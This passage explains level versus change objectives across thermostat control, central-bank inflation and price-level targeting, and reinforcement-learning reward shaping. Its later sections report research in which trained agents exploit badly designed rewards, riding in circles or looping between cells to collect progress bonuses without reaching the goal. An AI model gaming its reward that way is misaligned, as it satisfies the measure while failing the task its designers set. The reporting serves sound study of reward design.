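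Humphrey's assessment of integral control deserves less weight. He calculates its loss as 26 by assuming that prices start out falling at a rate of 1, but his own equations imply a rate of 50. With that starting rate, integral control does about as well as a fixed money supply. He also warns that a lag in adjusting the money supply could reverse the ranking of proportional control and doing nothing, and this warning is more reliable.

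The loss formula also favours the most abrupt correction available, because it penalises the gap but not the steps taken to close it. Humphrey thinks Fisher would have rejected such a correction. Wages and debts do not fall as fast as prices, so forcing prices down at once would put people out of work and bankrupt firms that had borrowed.

### Noisy differences and wrong targets

Derivative control can reduce overshoot because it acts on a forecast, which FBSwiki describes as extending the error along its current slope. But small reading errors can produce a steep false slope. Suppose a thermometer's readings are typically off by 0.1 degrees, independently each time. The difference between two readings is then typically off by 0.14 degrees. In a room that warms by 3.6 degrees an hour, this error hardly matters between readings an hour apart. Between readings a second apart, the true change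 is only 0.001 degrees, so the error is 140 times as large as the change. *PID Control* (2020), a textbook chapter, warns that such forecasts can generate large unwanted control signals for many systems. Waiting longer between readings reduces the error in the slope but delays the response, which brings back the problem of the shower.

One weakness of a level objective is that somebody has to know the right level. If the installer mistakenly sets a heater to 26 degrees, it will warm a comfortable room from 20 to 26 and undo every attempt to cool it. The change heater would not push the room toward 26. How long that advantage lasts depends on the size of the mistake. If shocks are one degree per step and the level heater closes half the gap to its setting each time, its average squared distance from 20 settles at 36 + 4/3, or about 37. The change heater's average squared distance starts at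 zero and rises by 1 per step, so on average it stays closer to 20 for the first 37 steps and is further away after that.

A reference can also work in nearly every situation but fail in one. Woodman describes NavShoe, a system that tracks pedestrians with a motion sensor in the shoe. Whenever the foot is on the ground, the software sets the foot's estimated speed to zero, which stops the speed error from building up. On an escalator, the foot rests on a moving step, so setting its speed to zero introduces an error.

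## What has monetary policy shown about targeting inflation or the price level?

A central bank that aims for 2% inflation has a change objective for the *price level*, the average price of the things people buy. One that aims to keep the price level on a path set in advance has a level objective. Central banks that set a numerical goal nearly always target inflation. Economists have compared the two objectives for decades, mostly in mathematical models, because almost no country has tried targeting the price level.

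Suppose both kinds of bank plan for prices to rise by 2% a year from an index of 100, and a jump in oil prices leaves the index 3% above plan in the first year.

| Year | Planned prices | Inflation target: prices (inflation) | Price-level target: prices (inflation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 105.1 (5.1%) | 105.1 (5.1%) |
| 2 | 104.0 | 107.2 (2%) | 106.1 (1%) |
| 3 | 106.1 | 109.3 (2%) | 107.2 (1%) |
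| 4 | 108.2 | 111.5 (2%) | 108.2 (1%) |
| 5 | 110.4 | 113.7 (2%) | 110.4 (2%) |

The first bank gets inflation back to 2% and leaves prices permanently 3% above the old path. Economists call this *base drift*, because each year's target starts from the current price level. The second bank holds inflation at 1% for three years, until prices are back on the path. To do this in one year, it would have to make prices fall by 1%.

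Under an inflation target, the price level follows a random walk around its planned path. In *Beyond Inflation Targeting*, Kahn used US consumer prices without food and energy from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how far it might drift. If the index stood at 100 last year, it should be at about 152 in 20 years, with a 95% chance of lying between 147 and 157. If the bank instead closed half of any gap from the path each year, misses of the same size would give a range of about 151 to 153.

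The estimated range of 147 to 157 comes from an unusually calm period, and whether it is a problem is a matter of taste. When Kahn compared actual price levels under inflation targets in 2009, they had drifted less than one might fear. British and euro-area prices had stayed close to a 2% path because the misses happened to be small and offset one another. Canadian prices drifted below their path for about seven years and then came most of the way back. Swedish prices stayed below theirs. In New Zealand, where the target changed twice, prices were well above what someone relying on the original target would have expected.

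### Can a price-level target make inflation steadier?

The obvious drawback of a price-level target is that every overshoot of inflation requires an undershoot later. Stanley Fischer called such a target a bad idea in 1994 for this reason. A model by Haldane and Salmon, which Kahn describes, supports his view. When oil prices rise, the price level goes up and output falls. A central bank with a price-level target then has to reduce output further to bring prices back down.

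Svensson, in *Price Level Targeting vs. Inflation Targeting* (1996; journal version 1999), reached a different conclusion for a bank that cannot bind itself to future decisions. In his model, a fraction ρ of any deviation of employment from normal carries over to the next period. Inflation raises employment only when it is unexpected. In each period, the bank sees the latest shock and then chooses inflation, weighing its inflation target against employment.

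When employment is low, this bank accepts extra inflation to raise it. But people know how the bank behaves, so they expect extra inflation for as long as employment stays low, and the part they expect does nothing for jobs. With l for the deviation of employment from normal, the result is

inflation = constant − k·lₜ

where k depends partly on how much the bank cares about employment. If the same bank has a price-level target, the same reasoning applies to the price level, which ends up at its path plus a constant, minus k·lₜ. Inflation is the change in the price level, so

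inflation = π* − k·(lₜ − lₜ₋₁)

where π* is the rate at which the path rises. A long slump now raises prices once instead of adding to inflation every year. The variance of lₜ − lₜ₋₁ is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of lₜ. At ρ = 0.8 the multiple is 0.4, so the price-level target cuts the variance of inflation by 60%. At ρ = 0.5 the two targets tie, and at ρ = 0 the price-level target doubles the variance. Employment behaves identically under both.

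A central bank that wants more employment than the economy can sustain produces too much inflation on average if it has an inflation target. If it has a price-level target, it instead keeps prices too high by a constant amount, which doesn't add to inflation because inflation is the change in prices. Svensson therefore argues that even a society that cares only about inflation may do better to give its central bank a price-level target.

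The result depends on the bank being unable to commit. If the bank in the same model can commit, it responds only to new shocks. Under a price-level target it then has to reverse each response in the next period, which doubles the variance of inflation. Mistakes in controlling prices also move inflation twice under this target, once when they happen and once when the bank reverses them. If such mistakes matter, ρ has to be somewhat above 0.5 before a price-level target makes inflation less variable than an inflation target does.

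Other economists objected to the model's assumption that only surprise inflation affects output. Kahn reports that Vestin got a similar result from the now-standard model, in which firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect. Suppose higher costs would add 1 point to inflation. If firms expect the bank to hold inflation 0.3 points below normal next year to return prices to their path, they raise prices by less now, and inflation rises by only about 0.7 points. The bank can then control inflation with a smaller loss of output. *Price Level Stability* (2000) adds that when people look ahead in this way and believe the bank, even a bank that can commit should allow only limited base drift.

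Expectations matter most when interest rates are near zero and the bank cannot cut them much further. Borrowers care about the *real* interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If the interest rate is zero and everyone believes a 2% inflation target, the real rate is −2%. The real rate can be lower under a price-level target that rises 2% a year. If prices have fallen 3% below that target and people expect the bank to close the gap in three years, expected inflation is about 3% a year and the real rate is about −3%. A larger gap would lower the real rate further.

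### What it costs to take the drift back

These benefits mostly disappear if people base their expectations on past inflation. A promise of lower inflation next year then does not restrain prices today, and the bank has to bring prices down by depressing output. Haldane and Salmon assumed that people form expectations this way, which largely explains why they and Vestin disagree.

It is less clear how strongly people must believe that a central bank will keep to a price-level target. Kahn cites a Canadian study by MacLean and Pioro in which such a target still reduced the variability of inflation and output when only some people looked ahead, provided those people believed the new target immediately. In a model by Kryvtsov, Shukayev and Ueberfeldt, people suspect that the bank will return to its inflation target. The longer they suspect this, the smaller the gain from switching, and if the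 suspicion lasts long enough, switching causes a loss.

Gerberding, Gerke and Hammermann (2010), in *Price-level targeting when there is price-level drift*, raise an objection to price-level targeting that holds even when everyone looks ahead and believes the central bank. In many models the best policy lets prices drift somewhat, so a bank with a price-level target has to correct more than it should. Defenders of price-level targeting reply that the bank can limit the harm by returning prices to the target path slowly. Gerberding and colleagues tested this by giving a bank a deadline for returning either prices or inflation to target, and measuring how much worse off people were than under the best policy without a deadline.

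In a model with one kind of good, the reply holds. With a two-year deadline, the price-level target raised the welfare loss by 1.38% and the inflation target raised it by 0.89%. In a second model, some firms make intermediate goods and others turn them into final goods, and both kinds of firm change their prices only occasionally. In that model, the price-level target raised the loss by 51% and the inflation target by 31%. Extending the deadline to ten years reduced the extra loss to about 1% under the inflation target, but only to 41% under the price-level target.

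The difference comes from relative prices. If final-goods firms become less productive, final goods should become more expensive relative to intermediate goods. A central bank that must return final-goods prices to their old path forces intermediate-goods prices to do all the adjusting, which is wasteful because those prices are also slow to change. When Gerberding and colleagues made intermediate-goods prices almost fully flexible, the extra loss fell to 0.05%.

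In the second model, the loss under the best policy is only 0.077% of consumption, so the 51% increase under a price-level target amounts to about 0.04% of consumption. The target adds about the same amount in the first model, where the 1.38% increase is relative to a much larger loss. The two models have different shocks, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the added loss is small in both. The better-supported part of the objection is that patience does not always eliminate the added loss.

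### When nobody knows the right level

A central bank can choose its own price path, but it has to estimate the *natural rate of unemployment*, the rate at which inflation stays steady, and the estimates are poor. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, collected eleven estimates of the US natural rate for 1980, all made with hindsight, which ranged from 6.2% to 9.8%. In the early 1970s, American policymakers thought the rate was about 4%, but later estimates for that period are near 6%.

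A mistake of that kind directly distorts a policy that responds to levels. The best-known such policy is the *Taylor rule*, named after the economist John Taylor. In the version that Orphanides and Williams test, the interest rate equals an estimated natural interest rate plus inflation, plus half the amount by which inflation exceeds its target, minus the amount by which unemployment exceeds its estimated natural rate. A bank that takes either natural rate to be 4% when it is 6% sets interest rates 2 points too low for as long as the mistake lasts.

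Their alternative, a *difference rule*, needs neither estimate. Each quarter the bank starts from last quarter's interest rate, adds 0.35 points for every point of inflation above target, and subtracts 5.96 points for every point unemployment has risen. Orphanides and Williams compared such rules in a model of the US economy, fitted to data from 1969 to 2002, in which people act partly on what they expect to happen. The loss combines the variability of inflation, of unemployment around its true natural rate, and of changes in the interest rate. The third and fourth columns of the table give the results for rules that mix levels and changes, one tuned assuming the bank knows the natural rates and the other assuming it makes errors of the estimated size.

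| Size of the bank's errors about natural rates | Taylor rule | Mixed rule, tuned for no errors | Mixed rule, tuned for estimated errors | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 | 1.23 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| As estimated | 3.73 | 4.71 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| Twice as large | 8.85 | 15.16 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| Three times as large | 17.18 | 32.58 | 1.71 | 1.46 |

The rule that is best with perfect knowledge is the worst of the four once the bank makes errors. The difference rule performs slightly less well when there are no errors, but errors do not affect its performance. The mixed rule in the fourth column is slightly better for errors up to the estimated size, so the results support giving a doubtful level little weight rather than ignoring it.

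Orphanides and Williams also simulated conditions like those of the 1970s. Both natural rates rose by 1.5 points over two and a half years, and the central bank noticed only gradually. Under the Taylor rule, inflation peaked 3 points above target. Under the mixed rule tuned on the assumption of no errors, it peaked nearly 7 points above target and was still almost 3 points above after seven years. Under the difference rule, inflation still rose at first but returned to target much sooner.

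The difference rule still depends on levels, so its success does not show that change objectives work better in general. It has an explicit target for inflation and implicitly responds to the price level, which the bank can measure, unlike the level the rule ignores. Its quarterly responses to inflation add up, which makes them integral control of inflation. This is also proportional control of the price level, just as integral control of the car's speed is proportional control of its distance. If inflation runs 1 point above target for a year and unemployment ends where it began, the interest rate ends up 1.4 points higher, and it comes back down only when inflation falls below target or unemployment rises. Orphanides and Williams point out that the rule is closely related to price-level targeting.

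The difference rule does badly in models where people base their expectations on the past. In one such model, its loss was 5.13, compared with 2.19 for a mixed rule tuned for no errors, and it did better than the mixed rule only when errors were three times the estimated size. However, Levin, Wieland and Williams found in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (1998) that a difference rule tuned to one of four models came close to the best achievable in the other three, while more complicated rules typically did poorly outside the model they were tuned to. Orphanides and Williams found in *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* (2005) that difference rules also perform well when the public and the central bank are both still learning how the economy works.

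A *speed-limit policy* applies a similar idea to output. Central banks usually try to stabilise the *output gap*, the difference between actual output and its estimated trend. A bank with a speed-limit policy responds to whether the gap is widening or narrowing. In an example from Walsh (2003), actual and trend growth both fall from 4% to 2%, but the bank doesn't notice the change in trend. The true gap stays at zero, while the bank estimates it at about −2% after one year, −4% after two and −6% after three. A bank that responds to the level of the gap therefore keeps cutting interest rates. The estimated change in the gap is also wrong, but only by about 2 points each year.

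Walsh (2001), in *Speed Limit Policies*, set measurement aside and found a second advantage. When costs rise, the best policy is to promise that output will stay below trend for some time, because the promise lowers expected inflation and so lowers inflation now. A bank that cannot commit will break the promise and close the gap as soon as the shock has passed. With Walsh's main settings, this raises the loss by 8.4% compared with the best policy. If the bank minimises inflation squared plus a weight λ times the squared *change* in the gap, looking no further than the current period, it chooses

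inflation = −(λ/κ)·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

where x is the output gap and κ measures how strongly the gap affects inflation. That is exactly the condition for the best policy. Closing the gap quickly would now count as a large change, so the bank does what it could not credibly promise to do. The sum of the right-hand side also telescopes, so once output is back at trend, prices are back on their original path. In this model, then, a change objective for output produces a restoring force for prices.

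Walsh concedes that no real bank is so short-sighted, but he finds that a speed-limit policy still beats inflation targeting for a bank that looks ahead, unless inflation depends mainly on its own past. Bodenstein and Zhao (2017) found that a speed-limit policy consistently beat both inflation and price-level targeting in models fitted to data when the bank could not commit. *Chasing the gap*, however, finds that the speed-limit rules economists commonly put into their models are less than optimal, mainly because they respond too weakly to inflation.

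### Price-level targets in practice

Sweden is the only country known to have adopted an explicit price-level target. It left the gold standard in September 1931, during the Great Depression, and targeted that month's consumer price index, which was set at 100. According to Kahn, the index stayed between 98.4 and 101.6 until 1936. Prices rose in 32 months, fell in 21 and did not change in 14. Industrial production fell by 21% from 1929 to 1932, less than half the fall in the United States.

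The production figures are weak evidence about the target's effect, since about two of those three years came before it existed. Sweden also left gold when it adopted the target, so one cannot separate the target's effect from that of a cheaper currency. Because the price index stayed within 1.6% of 100 in those years, the Swedish central bank never had to reverse a large overshoot, which is the part of the policy that critics fear. In 1937 the index rose above 102, and Sweden gave up the target that year to keep its currency from rising against the pound.

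Canada came closest to trying again. Its central bank began a large research programme on price-level targets in 2006, but the country kept its inflation target in 2011, 2016 and 2021. The 2021 agreement runs to the end of 2026.

A compromise is to target average inflation over several years. Taken literally, this can make inflation cycle indefinitely, as Kahn shows with a three-year average of 2%. After one year at 3%, the bank must aim for 1%, then 2%, and then 3% again. The return to 3% is needed because the 1% year is still in the average and the earlier 3% year has dropped out. Prices nevertheless stay close to their path.

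The US Federal Reserve adopted a looser version of price-level targeting in August 2020, after years in which inflation had mostly run below 2% and interest rates had been close to zero. It said it would seek inflation that averaged 2% over time, and that after a period below 2% it would probably aim for moderately higher inflation for a while. It gave no formula for the average and did not promise to make up for inflation above 2%, so the policy was designed to return the price level toward its earlier path only when inflation had been too low.

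Inflation then rose past 2% in the spring of 2021 and reached about 7% in mid-2022 on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to bring inflation back towards 2%, but did not try to return prices to their earlier path. In August 2025 it dropped the promise to make up for low inflation. Jerome Powell, its chair at the time, said that the idea of deliberately letting inflation run moderately above 2% had proved irrelevant, and that the 2020 strategy had been too closely tied to a period of very low interest rates.

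Some critics blame the 2020 strategy for the Federal Reserve's slowness to raise rates in 2021. It may have contributed, but Britain's central bank had an ordinary inflation target, and inflation there still passed 11% in October 2022. The episode is an even weaker test of price-level targeting, because the Federal Reserve had never promised to push inflation below 2% for years afterwards, as a price-level target would have required.

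## When does rewarding progress change what an agent learns?

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that starts by acting at random almost never reaches a distant goal, so Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded it for driving towards the goal, with no penalty for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

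Researchers call such extra rewards *reward shaping*. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each step subtracts 1 point, except the step into the goal, which adds 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each of the three steps from one position to the next, riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting or a time limit, another round trip always raises the total. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without any extra points.

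### A hint that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to make this repair in general. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, for how promising it is. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives, on top of the task's own reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. By the theorem, a policy is best with the extra reward if and only if it is best without it. This holds for any potential, however misleading. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell added the partial converse that no other form of extra reward can guarantee that the best policies stay the same unless the designer knows how the environment responds to actions and what rewards it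 gives.

The proof extends the earlier result to any state. Whatever the agent does from that state onwards, the γ-weighted differences add up to minus the state's potential. Let Q(s, a) be the largest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The extra reward changes that return to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). If two actions are worth 10 and 7 in a state with a potential of 4, they are now worth 6 and 3, so the first is still better.

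Klassen's formal version starts from the equation that defines Q. An action is worth its immediate reward r plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. This is the same equation again, with r + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the value.

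A counterexample shows the converse. An extra reward of any other form can add up to different totals for two courses of action from the same state. One can then construct an environment where the course with the smaller total earns more of the original reward, but by less than the difference in extra reward. As a result, the worse course has the higher combined reward.

### Endings and revised potentials

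Tasks that end need one more rule, because the extra reward can otherwise change which final state the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an agent choosing between two final states. One is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000. The starting potential is zero, so with the extra reward the choices earn 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The agent prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

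The guarantee fails here because, in a task that ends, the total of the γ-weighted differences also depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. He had earlier suggested dropping the extra reward from the last step instead, but then the same problem can arise one step earlier.

Under this rule the agent gives back the potential it has built up when it finishes, but the factor γ keeps this from discouraging it from finishing. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is next to the goal, in a state with a potential of 50. Finishing brings an extra reward of 0 − 50 = −50. Waiting brings 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5 at every step, which after discounting also adds up to −50 if the agent waits forever. Without γ in the formula, waiting would bring no penalty, and an agent whose reward for finishing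 was less than 50 might never finish.

The same factor can penalize real progress in the short run. In the state with a potential of 50, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.5 earns a negative extra reward. If potentials are negative, a small step backwards can earn a positive one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that continuous potentials can't avoid both errors.

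Designers often revise a potential during training as they, or a model, learn which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each state's potential is fixed when the agent arrives. Suppose an agent enters a state with a potential of 2, and the estimate rises to 5 while the agent is there. The formula must still subtract 2 when the agent leaves. Subtracting 5 would penalise the agent for a change in the estimate, and the middle terms would no longer cancel.

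In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in a published method for learning a potential from advice. The method gave potentials to actions as well as states, so the extra reward could lower the values of two actions in the same state by different amounts. These amounts depend on the current potentials, not the initial ones, so the method's inventors were wrong to argue that starting all potentials at zero would prevent harm.

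Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents without advice learned the shortest route, but agents using the method did not. Adding the current potential back when choosing an action restored the guarantee, but even good advice then slowed learning. In their tests, it worked better to leave the reward unchanged, bias the agent's choices towards the advice, and gradually reduce that bias to zero.

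*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training. Its list of unresolved questions includes how fast a potential can change before it disrupts learning.

### An experiment in two grid worlds

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports the most direct test of rewarding only gains. The researchers trained 160 agents, ten for each of 16 combinations of task, field of view and reward. They registered the conditions, measures and tests before each experiment. They chose one set of ten as a follow-up after seeing earlier results.

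Each agent had to cross a small grid from one corner to the opposite one. A line of wall in one task, or lava in the other, crossed the grid with a single opening, and the map changed every episode. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no task reward. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, less for slower routes, and each episode lasted at most 324 steps. The agents had no memory and saw only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

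Some agents received only this task reward. For others, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. They measured the distance either in a straight line or along the shortest route around obstacles. A last group earned the straight-line gains but lost nothing for moving away:

extra reward = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

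The table gives the success rate averaged over training, where 1 would be success from the start. The number in brackets is how many of the ten agents never learned the task.

| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
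| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | Not tested |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | Not tested |

All 20 agents that were rewarded only for gains failed, and nearly all their final test episodes contained loops. When the reward used the same distances but the full potential formula, 17 of 20 agents learned.

The profit from a loop explains the failures. An agent that returns to where it began has the same potential as before, so its gains and losses are equal. If only gains count, the loop earns half the total of all the ups and downs. The simplest loop goes back and forth between two neighbouring cells and takes six actions: a step, two turns, a step back and two more turns. The start is √72, or about 8.5, cells from the goal, so one step straight towards the goal gains at most 1/8.5 = 0.118. Repeated forever at γ = 0.99, the loop earns

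0.118 × (1 + γ⁶ + γ¹² + …) = 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

Going directly to the goal earns less than that, because the gains along the way add up to 1 before discounting and the task reward is less than 1.

This simplest loop would earn about 6.4 undiscounted points in an episode of 324 steps, but the trained agents earned 11.0 to 11.5 per episode. An agent could earn about that much by going back and forth over three cells in line with the goal, because it would spend less of its time turning.

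Under the full formula, an agent still earns a little extra reward from the six-action loop, about 0.06 each time if the loop begins where the potential is −1. If it repeats the loop forever, these rewards add up to 1 after discounting. Going to the goal also earns 1 in extra reward, so the loop has no advantage, and only going to the goal earns the task reward.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

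The theorem is only about which policy is best, so adding a potential can still change what an agent does while learning. In the lava task with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava when agents had only the task reward, compared with 53.3% with the straight-line potential and 28.9% with the shortest-path potential. With the smaller view, the share rose from 18.7% to 58.2% with the straight-line potential and to 43.0% with the shortest-path potential.

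Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted this from the rule that potentials must be zero where an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. A step into lava raises it to zero, which gives a reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal bring the same extra reward, but only reaching the goal also brings the task reward. An agent that has rarely reached the goal has little experience of that difference. Lowering the potential next to the lava did not improve learning. The agents rewarded only for gains had the lowest rate of early deaths, 7.7%, but they never learned to cross.

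The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task because the agents mainly struggled to find the opening. With the larger view and no extra reward, the agent had not crossed the lava line in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, whereas the straight-line one can lead into the lava. The shortest-path potential's improvement over the task reward alone was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

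In the wall task, agents did well without help. The straight-line potential made no clear difference with the larger view and slowed learning with the smaller one (p = 0.002). With the shortest-path potential and the smaller view, three of ten agents moved in loops and never learned.

One possible cause of the failures was the small extra reward for standing still. At the starting distance, it is 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over 324 steps before discounting. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more total reward, without discounting, than episodes that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised all the potentials by 1, except where episodes end, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. Two of ten agents still never learned, so this reward can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that agents with a small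 view may struggle to learn the altered values, or that the training software's rescaling of rewards may be the cause, but they tested neither idea.

The experiment used two small tasks and one training algorithm, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other settings. The potentials also used a map that the agents couldn't see, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the extra information from the benefit of giving it as a difference.

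In 2003, Wiewiora proved that for agents that keep a table of estimated values for their actions, a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates and leaving the reward alone. The potential acts as a first guess that experience gradually corrects, which helps explain why it can change learning without changing the best policy.

Even a potential that perfectly guesses each state's value can combine badly with the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper used the best achievable return from each state as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid. With that potential, the best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 failed to settle within 100,000 steps. When estimates start too high, every untried action looks better than the best one tried, and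 when they start too low, the agent keeps choosing the first mediocre action because it looks good by comparison.

### When the guidance is wrong

The guarantee is most useful when nobody can check every judgement behind the extra reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms with tasks such as opening a window or pressing a button. An AI model that handles images and text judged which of two pictures showed the task closer to completion. A second model learned from these judgements to score individual pictures.

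One method added the score itself to the reward at every step, which made it a level objective. The other used the score as a potential, so it rewarded changes in the score. In five tasks, the AI model's judgements were right between 55% and 75% of the time. Rewarding the change improved on the task reward alone in all five, while rewarding the level did about as well in two and interfered with learning in three. In two further tasks, the judgements were no better than chance. Rewarding the change still did slightly better than the task reward alone in those tasks, while rewarding the level did worse.

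If a useless position of the arm mistakenly gets a high score, an agent rewarded for the level receives that score at every step it stays there, whereas an agent rewarded for the change gains the points once for arriving and loses them when it leaves. The amounts also differed, because Müller and Kudenko capped the potential at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, while a score received at each of 500 steps can add up to much more. With only five runs per method and task, the exact differences are uncertain.

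They also replaced the AI model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. In the door-opening task, agents still learned to earn the task reward even when every answer was wrong. More accurate guidance clearly sped up learning only once about 60% of the answers were right.

### Curiosity and learning progress

A potential requires a person or model to judge how promising each state is. *Curiosity* rewards avoid this by using the agent's own predictions. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its *prediction error*, the difference between what it expected to observe and what it observed. A large error suggests that the agent has found something it does not yet understand.

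Some things remain unpredictable however long an agent watches them. The standard example is a television showing random noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) explains that an agent rewarded for prediction error in such an environment does no better than one that acts at random, because it can't learn to predict the noise and so keeps earning reward from it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a related curiosity reward leads agents to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

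*Novelty* rewards, which are higher for states that an agent has visited less often, can have the same problem. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another weakness that comes from a moving baseline. If the designer rescales novelty within each new batch of episodes, tiny differences between nearly identical episodes produce large rewards. The agent's rewards can then stay high while it explores less and less.

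One possible remedy is to convert a curiosity reward into a potential-based one, so that it can't change the best policy. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several such methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents rarely score by acting at random. One method subtracts all the curiosity reward at the end of the episode. The amount needed to cancel a reward grows by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, cancelling 1 point after 1,000 steps means subtracting about 23,000 points. Agents trained this way never scored, although Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once.

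Subtracting each reward one step later worked better but still gave significantly lower game scores than ordinary curiosity. Fading the curiosity reward to zero halfway through training worked well at first, but scores fell as the reward disappeared. So a reward that helps the agent find a good policy can be more useful than a guarantee about the best policy.

Forbes and colleagues' method keeps the curiosity reward but adjusts it when it would change which action is best for the game score. A version that phased in the adjustment scored higher than ordinary curiosity (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). The method goes beyond the potential-based form without contradicting Ng, Harada and Russell's converse, because it relies on what the agent has learned about the environment. It therefore also depends on how good the agent's estimates are.

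Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the fall in prediction error, or *learning progress*. Suppose an agent's error on the noisy television stays at about 10, while its error in a new corridor falls from 6 to 4, 3 and 2.5 as it learns. Rewarding the error itself would favor the television on every visit, whereas rewarding the fall in error gives 2, 1 and 0.5 for the corridor and about zero for the television. According to *Subjective functions* (2025), later work shares the important insight that improvement is a better reward for exploration than the current level of performance. The change objective is safer here because nobody knows how low the error can go, and a level objective would need that number for every part of the environment.

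The fall in error is hard to measure because noise can hide a small difference, as with the thermometer readings taken a second apart. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) trains a second model to predict how large the error was before the latest update. The reward compares this prediction with the current error, so an unusually large or small earlier error affects it less.

Forgetting is also a problem, because it lets a system make progress on the same thing twice. Suppose an agent reduces its error in a room from 8 to 2. While exploring elsewhere, it forgets what it learned about the room, and the error returns to 8. It then learns the room again. Its total reward depends on how the designer counts the rise in error.

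| What the designer counts | Reward for learning, forgetting and relearning |
|---|---|
| Every fall and every rise | 6 − 6 + 6 = 6 |
| Falls only | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Falls and rises, but only in the room where the agent is | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| The size of every change, whatever its direction | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |

Counting falls but not rises repeats the mistake with the bicycle. The third rule subtracts for rises but misses those that happen while the agent is elsewhere, much as the heater's morning reading came too late to catch the overnight cooling. An agent could therefore earn reward indefinitely by cycling through more rooms than it can remember. To catch the missed rises, the designer would have to keep testing the agent on everything it has learned. These rewards allow such a cycle, but the arithmetic doesn't show that agents will find it.

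Rewarding both increases and decreases in error can still make sense, since a rise in error may show that a skill needs more practice. *Subjective functions* discusses a related reward, the size of an agent's error in predicting its own future reward, whether the prediction is too high or too low. The paper notes that agents given this reward may pursue goals that turn out less rewarding than they expected.

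Subtracting reward for every rise in error can also mislead. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a system's error can stay level for a while, or even rise, while the system is still learning. A reward based on the change in error would count a level error as no progress and a rising error as unlearning. The paper proposes measuring progress from the adjustments inside the model, but acknowledges that this too is only a proxy. It adds that the gap between the proxy and actual progress is wider in reinforcement learning, where success depends on the return an agent earns rather than on how well it predicts.

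## Does paying for improvement stop language models from padding their work?

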